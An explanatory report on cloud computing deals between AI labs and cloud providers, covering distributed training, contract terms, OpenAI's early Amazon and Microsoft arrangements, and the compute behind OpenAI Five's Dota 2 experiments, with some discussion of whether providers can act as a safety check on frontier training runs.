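# Cloud computing partnerships between AI labs and cloud providers: research access, dependence and safety oversight

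## How large AI experiments run on rented computers

Cloud providers rent out computers in their data centers, and the largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In a cloud computing partnership, a provider makes a long-term deal to supply the computers an AI lab uses to train and run its models, and usually gets more than rent in return. The best-known deals are with OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop general-purpose AI models. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The labs had in turn promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' cloud services.

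### What a cloud provider rents out

An AI data center is a building full of servers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Each server holds general-purpose processors (CPUs) and accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculations. Nvidia's GPUs are the most familiar accelerators, and Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs and Trainium. An accelerator is fast because it has many small cores, each of which performs one simple operation on a whole array of numbers at once. This suits neural networks, whose training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), AI data centers differ from ordinary ones in having far more accelerators and in letting them exchange data at high speed. Labs also rent storage for their training data and for the copies of the model they save during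 training.

The provider's scheduling software takes a customer's request, finds free machines, starts them, monitors their temperature and power use, and records usage for billing. The usage records also give the provider a rough idea of what kind of job is running. Many customers get a "virtual" machine, which is a slice of a server with its own operating system, but a lab running a large experiment normally has whole servers to itself. It may rent them as "bare metal", which means the lab manages all the software while the provider keeps control of the network.

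### One training step on many machines

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts its data well. One accelerator is enough to train a small model. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, with about 128 million parameters on a single Nvidia card. The card processed about 105,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so 3 billion tokens would take roughly 8 hours. A model ten times the size, running at a tenth of the speed, would take more than three years to process a trillion tokens.

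Memory runs out even sooner. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes before training starts, and training often needs four to ten times as much. A single accelerator has tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes.

So labs spread the work. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and they divide the data among themselves. One step then goes like this:

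1. Each machine runs its share of the data through the model and measures how wrong the predictions were.
2. Each machine works backward through the model to compute a gradient, which records, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The gradient therefore has as many numbers as the model has parameters.
3. The machines average their gradients in an operation known as all-reduce, which leaves every machine with the same average.
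4. Every machine makes the same small adjustment to its parameters, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

In symbols, if N machines have gradients g₁ to g_N and the step size is η, each machine replaces its parameters w with w − η(g₁ + … + g_N)/N. Most labs use a more elaborate update rule, but the exchange between machines is the same. With eight GPUs and a batch of 524,288 tokens, training Avesani and colleagues' small model requires one exchange of 256 megabytes per step.

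The averaging is where the network comes in. The crude way to do it is for every machine to send its whole gradient to every other machine. If the gradient takes up M bytes, each machine then sends (N − 1) × M bytes, which gets out of hand quickly. The standard ring method does much better. The machines form a circle and cut the gradient into N equal pieces. Each machine passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum along. After N − 1 passes, every machine holds one piece that includes everyone's contribution. The finished pieces then travel round the circle for another N − 1 passes, until every machine has all of them. Each pass moves M/N bytes, so the total that each machine sends is

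2 × (N − 1)/N × M bytes,

which stays just under 2M however many machines take part. Patarasuk and colleagues proved in 2009 that no all-reduce method uses bandwidth better, according to the survey *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020).

A model with 1 billion parameters and two-byte gradients has 2 gigabytes of gradients to average, so each machine in a large ring sends about 4 gigabytes, or 32 gigabits, per step. How long that takes depends on the speed of the link. In the mid-2010s, data-center Ethernet commonly ran at 10 gigabits per second, and InfiniBand, a type of network made for supercomputers, commonly ran at 56. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* gives a speed of 800 gigabits per second between racks for the company's recent machines. For illustration, the last column below assumes that each step's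 computation takes one second and that the exchange starts only after the computation finishes.

| Link speed (gigabits per second) | Time to send 4 gigabytes | Share of each step spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 seconds | 76% |
| 56 | 0.6 seconds | 36% |
| 800 | 0.04 seconds | 4% |

On the slowest network, the chips sit idle about three quarters of the time, and a lab that rents them by the hour still pays for that time. With the crude method and 100 machines, even the 56-gigabit link would need 28 seconds per step. Real systems waste less time than the table shows, because engineers overlap the exchange with the computing and process several portions of data between exchanges. But links rarely run at their rated speed, and a few slow machines can hold up all the others.

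Larger models put even more load on the network because no single accelerator can hold a full copy. One solution, pipeline parallelism, places a few of the model's layers on each accelerator, which sends its results to the next. Another, tensor parallelism, splits the arithmetic inside each layer. For their small model on eight GPUs, Avesani and colleagues calculate that tensor parallelism requires exchanging about 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward part of a step. Each GPU would have to send data at roughly 470 gigabits per second to keep up, according to the ring formula. Labs therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where chips have much faster direct links, and use the wider network for less frequent exchanges.

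A thousand accelerators scattered around a cloud are a different product from a thousand in one cluster. When Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016) explained in *OpenAI and Microsoft* why OpenAI was moving to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, they mentioned both its GPUs and its InfiniBand network. Microsoft's *Azure NC Virtual Machines Availability* (2017) advertised that network for jobs spread over hundreds of machines, whereas the design in Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) puts hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network. As recently as 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large system required all the chips to be in one place, but Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes several sites working on one job.

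Training now includes work such as generating synthetic data, in which machines produce text for later use and hardly need to communicate with one another. A lab can run this work on cheaper, less tightly connected machines.

### Why labs rent

The most obvious reason to rent is the upfront cost. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build. Very few companies can raise that much before they have anything to sell, but a cloud provider can, and it can spread the cost over many customers and years.

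Speed is another reason to rent. A new data center needs land, permits, construction and a power supply before its chips can run. Anthropic spent much of the past year scrambling for cloud deals because demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork took it by surprise, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Construction alone probably could not have kept up with that demand.

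Renting also lets a lab move to new chips without being left owning old ones. FTC staff wrote in January 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not sell the accelerator chips they designed, so a lab that wanted one company's chips had to rent them from that company.

Large AI clusters offer much less of the cloud's standard advantage, which is that customers can rent what they need and return it an hour later. In late 2023, some developers waited months for accelerators. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Aran Khanna of the cloud-cost company Archera described a market in which AI forces customers into multi-year GPU commitments.

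Prices also push labs toward long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors compared contracts by what a data center's builder earns per megawatt per year. Deals of three to six months brought in about $40 million, recent three-year deals over $20 million, and five-year deals $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Building costs, spread over five years, were $8.6 million to $11.4 million. A lab that wants a price anywhere near cost therefore has to commit to years of rent, which means taking on much of the risk that renting was supposed to avoid.

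### What the two sides exchange

Rent is only part of most partnerships. These are the main terms, with what each usually gives the two sides:

| Term | What the lab gets | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Credits: a sum the lab can spend only on the provider's services | Compute without paying cash | A customer whose software already runs on its machines |
| Discounts: a price below the public rate | More experiments for the same money | A large customer that might have gone elsewhere |
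| Reserved capacity: machines the provider holds for the lab for a set period | Confidence that the chips will be there | Steady use of expensive equipment |
| Minimum commitment: a sum the lab owes whether or not it uses the capacity | A lower price and a firmer claim on supply | Income it can count on when it decides what to build |
| Exclusivity: a term that binds the lab to one provider, or gives one partner sole rights to its models | Better terms or priority in return | Business, or models, that its rivals cannot have |
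| Equity: a share in the ownership of the lab | Cash | A share of any rise in the lab's value, and sometimes influence |
| Revenue share: a percentage of one side's sales | Money up front, or a cut of what the provider sells | Income that grows with the lab's success |
| Model license: permission to use or sell the lab's models | Access to the provider's customers | Leading models it did not have to train |

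Outsiders rarely see the exact discounts that AI labs get. Google publicly offered about 56% off certain GPU machines to customers who committed for three years. FTC staff found that some partner labs got significantly larger discounts than certain advertised ones, but could not say whether other big customers had privately negotiated equally good terms.

Cloud providers' investments in AI labs tend to come with commitments to spend on the provider's cloud. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by the FTC's count of public reports, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. FTC staff call this "circular spending" because the investor gets much of its money back as revenue, which makes the investment less risky than it looks. One provider noted internally that it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

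Minimum commitments have since grown far larger. Anthropic's filing to go public shows that it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the providers deliver.

### Access, dependence and oversight

Whether such a deal is good for research and safety depends on who gets to run large experiments, which party relies on the other, and who outside the lab can see or stop a dangerous experiment.

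*Research access* is the ability to get enough compute, in one well-connected cluster and for long enough, to run a frontier experiment, meaning one at or near the largest scale or highest capability of its time. Having the money is not always enough. In 2023 one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs in short bursts and could not sign long contracts. Another internal document included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs. One lab's access can therefore leave another short of GPUs, so a partnership that lets its own lab run bigger experiments may not help research elsewhere and may even set it back.

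*Dependence* is how much one side would lose if the other ended the deal or changed its terms. A lab's losses would be partly contractual, such as payments it still owes after it leaves, and partly technical. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, and Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's, so a lab that switches between them has to rewrite the software that deals directly with the chips. Providers also depend on labs. If a lab cannot pay what it has promised, its provider is left with buildings that have no tenant, and a bigger tenant is probably harder to replace.

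*Safety-relevant oversight* means that someone outside the lab can both find out about a dangerous experiment and limit or stop it. The experiment might be a training run likely to produce a model that could help attackers break into critical systems, or a test in which a model could do damage outside the test environment. The ability to switch off a cluster is of little use without knowing what is running on it. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could secure models against theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules.

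The information that providers already get from their partners is mostly not about safety. FTC staff found that one provider received weekly revenue figures, which would help an investor judge its stake but would not show whether a model was dangerous. Providers can also have a conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues worry that a developer that owns its data centers is both provider and customer, and so has reasons to hide violations. A provider that holds equity in its tenant and takes a share of the tenant's revenue is partly in the same position, because stopping an experiment may cost it rent and lower the value of its investment.

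## OpenAI's first cloud deals, with Amazon in 2015 and Microsoft in 2016

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab co-chaired by Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Within a year it had arranged heavily discounted computing from both Amazon and Microsoft. Most of what outsiders know about those deals comes from a lawsuit that Musk later brought against OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's turn toward profit. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers picked many of the exhibits, so the record is partial, but it includes emails written during the negotiations.

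### Amazon's founding donation

OpenAI's launch post (2015) listed Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, among donors who had together committed $1 billion. The lab expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. The $1 billion figure was Musk's idea. In an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he argued that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever the others did not.

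OpenAI's post gave no details of Amazon's contribution. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, reviewed by GeekWire, lists the terms as $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds, with the contract up for renewal that September. Microsoft was competing for the account, so its figures may not be exact. If they are right, the "donation" was a purchase at an 80% discount.

The day after OpenAI's launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?" He also wondered how the lab could be truly open if it was tied only to Amazon's cloud.

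### OpenAI's cluster software

OpenAI's *Infrastructure for deep learning* (2016) describes how the lab used Amazon's machines. Researchers tested most ideas quickly on a single computer and scaled up only the promising ones into jobs that ran on many GPUs for days, so demand was very uneven. Within a few weeks, one experiment went from a single Titan X, the Nvidia card in most of OpenAI's own servers, to 60 of them and then to nearly 1,600 GPUs on Amazon.

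OpenAI shared out the machines using Kubernetes, an open-source program for running jobs on a cluster. A researcher packs a job and the software it needs into a "container", and Kubernetes assigns it to a machine with room for it. The same container can run on a lab's own servers or on a rented machine. OpenAI still needed a good way to rent more machines when jobs piled up. Amazon had a tool for this, but it added machines gradually until the shortage ended, even though the cluster already had exact information on what each job required.

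OpenAI therefore wrote its own tool, kubernetes-ec2-autoscaler, and released the code in August 2016. The program keeps repeating the same few steps:

1. It asks Kubernetes what the jobs need and how much capacity the cluster has.
2. If the cluster is short, it calculates which machines would fill the gap and requests them from Amazon. Where it can, it puts machines that it was about to give up back to work instead.
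3. If one of Amazon's regions has no machines left, it tries another.
4. If the cluster has too many machines, it stops sending jobs to some of them, waits for their current work to finish and hands them back.

OpenAI needed the third step in practice. Its cluster spanned three Amazon regions because the low price did not guarantee that machines would be available, and OpenAI's bursts of work sometimes used up all the capacity available in one region.

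Kubernetes also made it easier for OpenAI to leave Amazon because it runs on any cloud, although the autoscaler relied on an Amazon feature and would have needed changes elsewhere. Portability was one of OpenAI's main reasons for choosing this setup, according to *OpenAI*, a case study by CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes. OpenAI also planned to keep some servers of its own "for the long haul" so that it could try out different GPUs and networks. It moved to Azure in early 2017 and kept running some experiments in its own data centers.

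### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft and OpenAI had signed a confidentiality agreement in March 2016, so they were probably talking months before the Amazon contract came up for renewal. According to the August slide deck, "OpenAI on Azure Big Compute", Microsoft hoped to win a high-profile customer from Amazon, create a "halo effect" for its new GPU machines and attract developers and startups who did not yet use Azure. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's aims also included "thought leadership" in AI.

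In late August, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years, and asked if Musk minded leaving Amazon. Musk slightly preferred Microsoft because he thought better of Nadella than of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, though he hated Microsoft's marketing department. Altman said Amazon had become difficult about contract terms, "especially on marketing commits", and that its technical offering was not that good. *Elon Musk pushed OpenAI into working with Microsoft and Azure*, published by Windows Central, quotes a court filing that credits Musk with helping to arrange the Azure supply. The emails suggest a smaller role, at least at this stage, since Altman already had an offer when he asked for Musk's opinion.

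On September 16, Altman sent Musk the term sheet, which the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduce. It was a nonbinding outline of a contract that Microsoft would draft, and the two sides hoped to sign three days later.

Microsoft would supply computing with a list price of $60 million over three years, and OpenAI would pay $10 million. That is about 17 cents per dollar of list price, compared with 20 cents in the Amazon deal, so the same $10 million would buy a fifth more computing. The two companies' list prices may not be comparable, however, and the gap is small enough that price alone probably does not explain the switch. If OpenAI used less than $10 million worth of computing, it would owe the difference at the end of the term. Minimum commitments of this kind now run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

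Under the Microsoft deal, OpenAI would start with a share of a preview cluster in the south-central United States. It would then get a quota on clusters of Nvidia K80 GPUs that Microsoft planned to open in the last quarter of 2016, "with the intention of more capacity" in early 2017. The two companies would draw up a plan for increasing usage over at least 30 days. Microsoft would choose the machines' locations based on availability and keep OpenAI informed. Splitting the machines between distant sites would have limited the size of a single experiment.

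Microsoft guaranteed that when OpenAI had two or more machines in a group, at least one would be reachable 99.95% of the time. This guarantee is much less useful for a training run that needs all its machines at once than for a website, which can keep running on one server.

**Products and publicity.** OpenAI would evaluate three Microsoft products and suggest improvements: the deep-learning toolkit CNTK, the job scheduler Azure Batch and the data-processing service HDInsight. OpenAI mostly used TensorFlow, Google's competitor to CNTK, and could choose whether to adopt Microsoft's products. But it would help "evangelize" them to researchers and developers, and promote Azure as its preferred public cloud. Altman and Nadella would announce the partnership together at Ignite, a Microsoft conference.

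Musk replied about half an hour later that the proposal made him feel "nauseous", quoting the evangelizing clause. He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time without a contract, with both sides free to stop at any time. Altman answered that he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the section. He wrote that OpenAI had also originally asked only for spare time, "but the team wanted more certainty that capacity will be available." Musk replied, "No certainty either way. No contract."

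The researchers had a point, because a lab can plan a large experiment only if it knows the machines will still be available next month. But a provider that guarantees this will usually want something in return, and Musk was willing to give up the guarantee to avoid such obligations.

Four days later Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, reported that Microsoft had conceded. OpenAI would make a "good faith effort" at its own discretion and would do no evangelizing, and either side could end the agreement at any time. Teller did not mention the minimum payment, so it is unclear whether it was dropped. Musk accepted, as long as Microsoft did not use the deal in "active messaging".

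### What the $50 million was

Teller described the revised agreement as "a full $50m", and accounts differ on what this meant. When the emails came out in 2024, GeekWire interpreted the figure as a payment from OpenAI, which would mean that OpenAI's bill rose from $10 million to $50 million because Musk refused to do marketing.

The $50 million was much more likely the size of the discount, since $60 million minus a $10 million payment leaves $50 million. Altman had used the same figure for the "donation" in August. When Musk asked for a deal without a contract, Altman said he would see how much money he could get that way, so "full" presumably meant that Microsoft had not reduced the discount.

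In an email the following year, the Microsoft executive Brett Tanzer confirmed that OpenAI had "agreed to pay $10M for $60M in Azure services", according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. OpenAI was paying $0.24 per GPU-hour, against a list price of $1.15. If it had paid $50 million for $60 million of computing, the rate would have been about $0.96.

The GPU rate was 21% of list price, compared with 17% for the deal as a whole. Microsoft may have discounted other services more, though the quoted emails do not explain the difference.

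Tanzer also wrote that Microsoft had projected a loss of $15 million over the three years. Since OpenAI was to pay $10 million, Microsoft must have expected to spend about $25 million on computing that it priced at $60 million. The deal was worth $50 million to OpenAI only if OpenAI would otherwise have paid full price, and Microsoft expected to lose less than a third of that amount.

### What the companies announced

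Both organizations announced the partnership on November 15, 2016. The table sets what they told the public beside what they had discussed in private.

| Subject | Term sheet and emails | Public announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million for $60 million of computing | Not mentioned |
| Hardware | K80 GPUs, as Microsoft opened new clusters | K80 GPUs with InfiniBand networking, and newer Pascal GPUs soon |
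| Number of machines | Not specified | "Thousands to tens of thousands" in the coming months |
| Research results | No terms on publication or ownership | OpenAI will publish results and release software |
| Ending the deal | Either side, at any time | Not mentioned |

At $1.15 per GPU-hour, $60 million buys about 52 million GPU-hours, enough to run 2,000 GPUs continuously for three years, or 10,000 for about seven months. OpenAI could have afforded 10,000 GPUs only in short bursts, unless it was counting on another deal. In his email, Tanzer expected the whole allowance to last half the planned time, which suggests that OpenAI did use the machines heavily. Microsoft turned down a much larger request in 2017.

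After more than two years of using Kubernetes, OpenAI had passed 2,500 machines in its largest cluster, all on Azure, according to the OpenAI post quoted in Changelog's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 Nodes*. Some of those machines had no GPUs, but OpenAI ran its very largest jobs outside Kubernetes. "Thousands" therefore looks realistic, while "tens of thousands" looks more like an ambition.

OpenAI was also using the new GPU machines before the general public could rent them. Mackie (2016) reported in *Microsoft Extends AI Push with OpenAI Deal, Azure Enhancements* that the machines, one type of which came with InfiniBand, would not be available to the public until December 1.

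Musk's condition about active messaging was not met. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft published a post titled *Choose Azure, like OpenAI did, to power your compute intensive workloads* (2016), and it also made a promotional video, *Why OpenAI chose Azure*. In its main announcement, Microsoft wrote that OpenAI had picked Azure partly for Azure Batch and CNTK, two of the products in the discarded evangelizing clause. Brockman and colleagues mentioned neither product in OpenAI's own post but promised Microsoft feedback on Azure. Microsoft got much of the publicity it had asked for, and OpenAI only had to let its name be used. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw's text), the judge in Musk's lawsuit later described the arrangement as discounted computing "in exchange for being named as a sponsor".

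OpenAI could change its promise to share its results with everyone. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, its research director, told Musk and the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was right for the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. In March, the chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine saying that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology. The term sheet left these decisions to OpenAI. It gave Microsoft no ownership of the research and outside researchers no right to see it.

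### Who gained access, and who could intervene

The deal helped OpenAI run larger experiments. A university group paying list price would have needed $60 million for the same computing, or $20 million a year. Musk, one of OpenAI's largest donors, was giving it cash at the same rate in 2016 and 2017, in payments of $5 million a quarter. OpenAI still had far less computing power than the biggest companies. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had around 100,000 GPUs.

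Researchers elsewhere benefited from OpenAI's published papers and software, but they had little chance of getting the same terms. Microsoft's slide deck shows that the company valued OpenAI largely for its fame, which an obscure lab with equally good ideas could not offer.

OpenAI was not yet very dependent on either provider. It had its own servers, software that it could move and two large companies competing for its business. It left Amazon less than two years after its founding, though it would return in 2025. The discount probably tied OpenAI to Microsoft more than anything in the contract did, because moving to a provider that charged list prices would have multiplied its computing bill by about six. Either side could end the contract, so Microsoft could withdraw the machines in the middle of an experiment. That risk was tolerable while Amazon was a plausible alternative, but it would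 grow if OpenAI's experiments came to need computing too expensive for any company to give away.

The term sheet contains no safety terms. It describes the computing as for OpenAI's "nonprofit research" and puts no other limits on the experiments. OpenAI did not have to report what it was training, and Microsoft had no right to inspect it. Microsoft could have stopped an experiment by ending the deal, but it would have had little way of knowing whether it should. In their emails about the terms, Altman and Musk argued about publicity and certainty of supply, and neither suggested that a cloud provider might act as a safety check.

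This is weak evidence about how seriously OpenAI took safety in general. A short commercial outline would not normally include a lab's safety policy, and OpenAI's founders had discussed safety elsewhere. In June 2015, Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". That November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. On its website in about 2017, OpenAI said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when they raised safety concerns. These plans dealt with releasing technology more than with training it, and they left the decisions to OpenAI. The experiments also gave a provider little reason to worry. One described in the August 2016 post was an attempt to generate realistic images.

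In March 2017, however, one funder did ask for a role in safety. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, twice the loss Microsoft had projected on its computing deal. As part of the partnership, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with another board member.

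## The Dota 2 experiments and Microsoft's refusal to fund them

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. In 2017 OpenAI was training software to play it, starting with a simpler one-on-one version. Training for the full game needed far more computing power than OpenAI received under its 2016 deal with Microsoft. Microsoft refused to pay for the extra computing, and OpenAI ran the main experiment on Google's cloud.

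### Sutskever's case for bigger experiments

In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI lacked key ideas, that top people produced those ideas, and that massive clusters "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had largely changed his mind. In emails from that summer, which OpenAI (2024) published in response to Musk's lawsuit, he explained why the lab needed more machines.

On June 12, 2017, Sutskever wrote that a lab can use its computers to run one big experiment quickly or many experiments at once. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Until recently, adding machines had done little to speed up a single experiment, so Google's huge clusters only let it try more things than a university could, which was "not a great advantage". But researchers had learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and CPUs on one job, so an experiment could be 100 times bigger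 than one machine could handle and still take about as long. He concluded that the smallest cluster a lab needed to stay competitive had grown 10 to 100 times.

A month later he added that slower labs could not just wait longer for their results. He argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, and that when an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads and improve on it. He also pointed to Facebook, which had trained an image-recognition model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency, although its cluster had unusually fast links.

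Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the hardware would cost at most $12 million and that running it would cost $5 million to $6 million over the next year. Running 5,000 GPUs for a year takes about 44 million GPU-hours, which would have cost roughly $50 million at Azure's list price but $10.5 million at the rate OpenAI was paying. The chips may not have been comparable, but OpenAI had good reason to ask Microsoft for more computing power before buying its own GPUs.

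### Microsoft's refusal

Musk called Nadella in June 2017 and asked for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs. Musk's lawyers later wrote that Nadella agreed to provide more discounted computing, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. But in an email after the call, Musk wrote that Nadella had promised to discuss the idea with his cloud team and that he thought there was "a good chance they will do it", GeekWire reported.

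On August 11, OpenAI's bot beat the professional player Danil "Dendi" Ishutin one-on-one at The International, the game's annual championship. Nadella sent congratulations. Later that month, Altman asked him to support the five-player version, which would cost "probably something like $300M at Azure list prices". OpenAI could pay for some of it, "but not that much".

The $300 million figure comes from Altman's request, which PC Gamer and Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* both quote from an exhibit released during the 2026 trial. An earlier public copy of Microsoft's internal reply had its numbers blacked out. The figure was only a rough estimate. At list price, the request was for five times as much computing as the 2016 deal.

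Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Nadella the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to make sense, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. He was willing to treat a reasonable loss as a marketing expense, but his team calculated that the new deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract, ten times the loss it had projected on the whole 2016 deal. Zander called this "a non-starter".

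Microsoft's marketing staff also disliked the project. They had taken earlier guidance from Nadella to mean that the company did not want to promote "machines beating humans". Zander thought they were reading the guidance too literally and still wanted to go ahead if the project made financial sense, so Microsoft probably refused because of the cost.

Altman then proposed a cheaper arrangement, in which OpenAI would work with Microsoft's Xbox business on gaming and share its technology and intellectual property in return for more sponsorship. This was a considerable concession, because the 2016 term sheet had given Microsoft no ownership of OpenAI's research. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits that OpenAI now wanted.

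### The January 2018 debate

By January 2018, Brett Tanzer had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone at Microsoft to sponsor a bigger deal. Tanzer also warned colleagues that OpenAI's staff had been visiting "across the lake", meaning Amazon's headquarters in Seattle.

Nadella was torn. Musk had told him that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than anyone inside Microsoft or among its partners. But Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from the work. He also wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing, according to Sherwood News.

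Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that AGI was near. He complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning machines that any other company could supply. Harry Shum, who led AI research, agreed that it made no financial sense to continue on those terms.

The main argument for paying was that OpenAI might otherwise move to Amazon. Scott worried that it would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left. He thought OpenAI was recruiting well and would become an influential voice, but doubted that its goodwill alone was worth the price. In an email, another executive described the worst case as OpenAI moving to Amazon, producing a big innovation and sharing it with Microsoft's competitors. PC Gamer attributes the email to Zander, while Sherwood News attributes it to Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft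 scientist.

Horvitz suggested that OpenAI work on AI that extends human abilities, perhaps even within Dota. He raised the idea with Brockman but sensed little interest. He suspected that the existing project was meant to show "how AI can crush humans" in support of Musk's warnings.

### The experiment on Google's cloud

OpenAI took the project to Google and trained the new system, OpenAI Five, through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. The system started with random moves and was not trained on human games. It played about 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones, so that it could still beat strategies it had stopped using.

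A typical game lasts 45 minutes and required about 20,000 decisions from each of the five players. For every decision, the model took in about 16,000 numbers describing what a human player could see, and chose from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, four groups of machines worked in a loop:

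1. Ordinary CPUs ran many games at once, at about half speed.
2. At each decision, they sent the state of the game to a pool of GPUs, which ran the model and returned an action.
3. About once a minute, the CPUs sent a record of recent play to another pool of GPUs, the optimizers. Each optimizer took a random sample of that play and computed a gradient. They then averaged their gradients by all-reduce and updated the model together.
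4. After every 32 updates, the optimizers sent the new version of the model to a central store, where the GPUs that chose the actions picked it up.

Only the optimizers were doing what people usually mean by training, and they accounted for less than a third of the bill.

| Machines | Job | Approximate share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | Running the games | 30% |
| GPUs | Choosing actions | 30% |
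| GPUs (optimizers) | Updating the model | 30% |
| Other machines | Storing versions, testing the model and other overhead | 10% |

According to OpenAI (2018), in June 2018 the system used 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores and played 180 years' worth of Dota a day. It later grew to as many as 1,536 optimizer GPUs. Each processed 1,920 moments of play per update, so a single update could use about 2.9 million moments.

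The final run lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, and included about 180 days of actual training. By the time of the system's biggest match, the optimizers had used about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so the total was around 6.7 × 10²² operations.

Dota's publisher, Valve, kept changing the game during those months, and OpenAI kept changing the model. Starting again each time would have been far too expensive, so OpenAI used a method it called "surgery", which transfers the old model's parameters into a new, often larger model that plays about as well as the old one. The team did this more than 20 times. By its own crude estimate, retraining from scratch after every major change would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40.

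Self-play can also save money by using interruptible machines, which cloud providers rent at a discount because they can take them back at short notice. This works well for the CPUs running the games, since the experiment loses only about a minute of play when one is reclaimed and then carries on. Losing an optimizer is more disruptive because each update needs gradients from all of them. If, hypothetically, the 30% of the bill spent on running games already included a 70% discount, those CPUs would have cost as much at full price as the entire actual bill, raising the project's total cost by 70%.

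OpenAI had hoped to beat a team of top professionals in August 2018. On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 characters and without a few items. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99% excluding the 3,140 that its opponents abandoned.

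### How well Sutskever's argument held up

The Dota results support Sutskever's view that scale is important. OpenAI had picked the game because it expected to need new algorithms, but later wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

Faster training required more total computing, however. Berner and colleagues compared training runs that used different amounts of play per update. Using eight times as much data per update required about eight times as many machines but made learning only about 2.5 times as fast, so the total computing needed to reach a given skill level rose by a factor of 8 / 2.5 = 3.2. They tested this only early in training and did not tune the settings separately for each amount of data. The benefit of using more data also seemed to grow as the model improved, so the true increase in computing may have been smaller.

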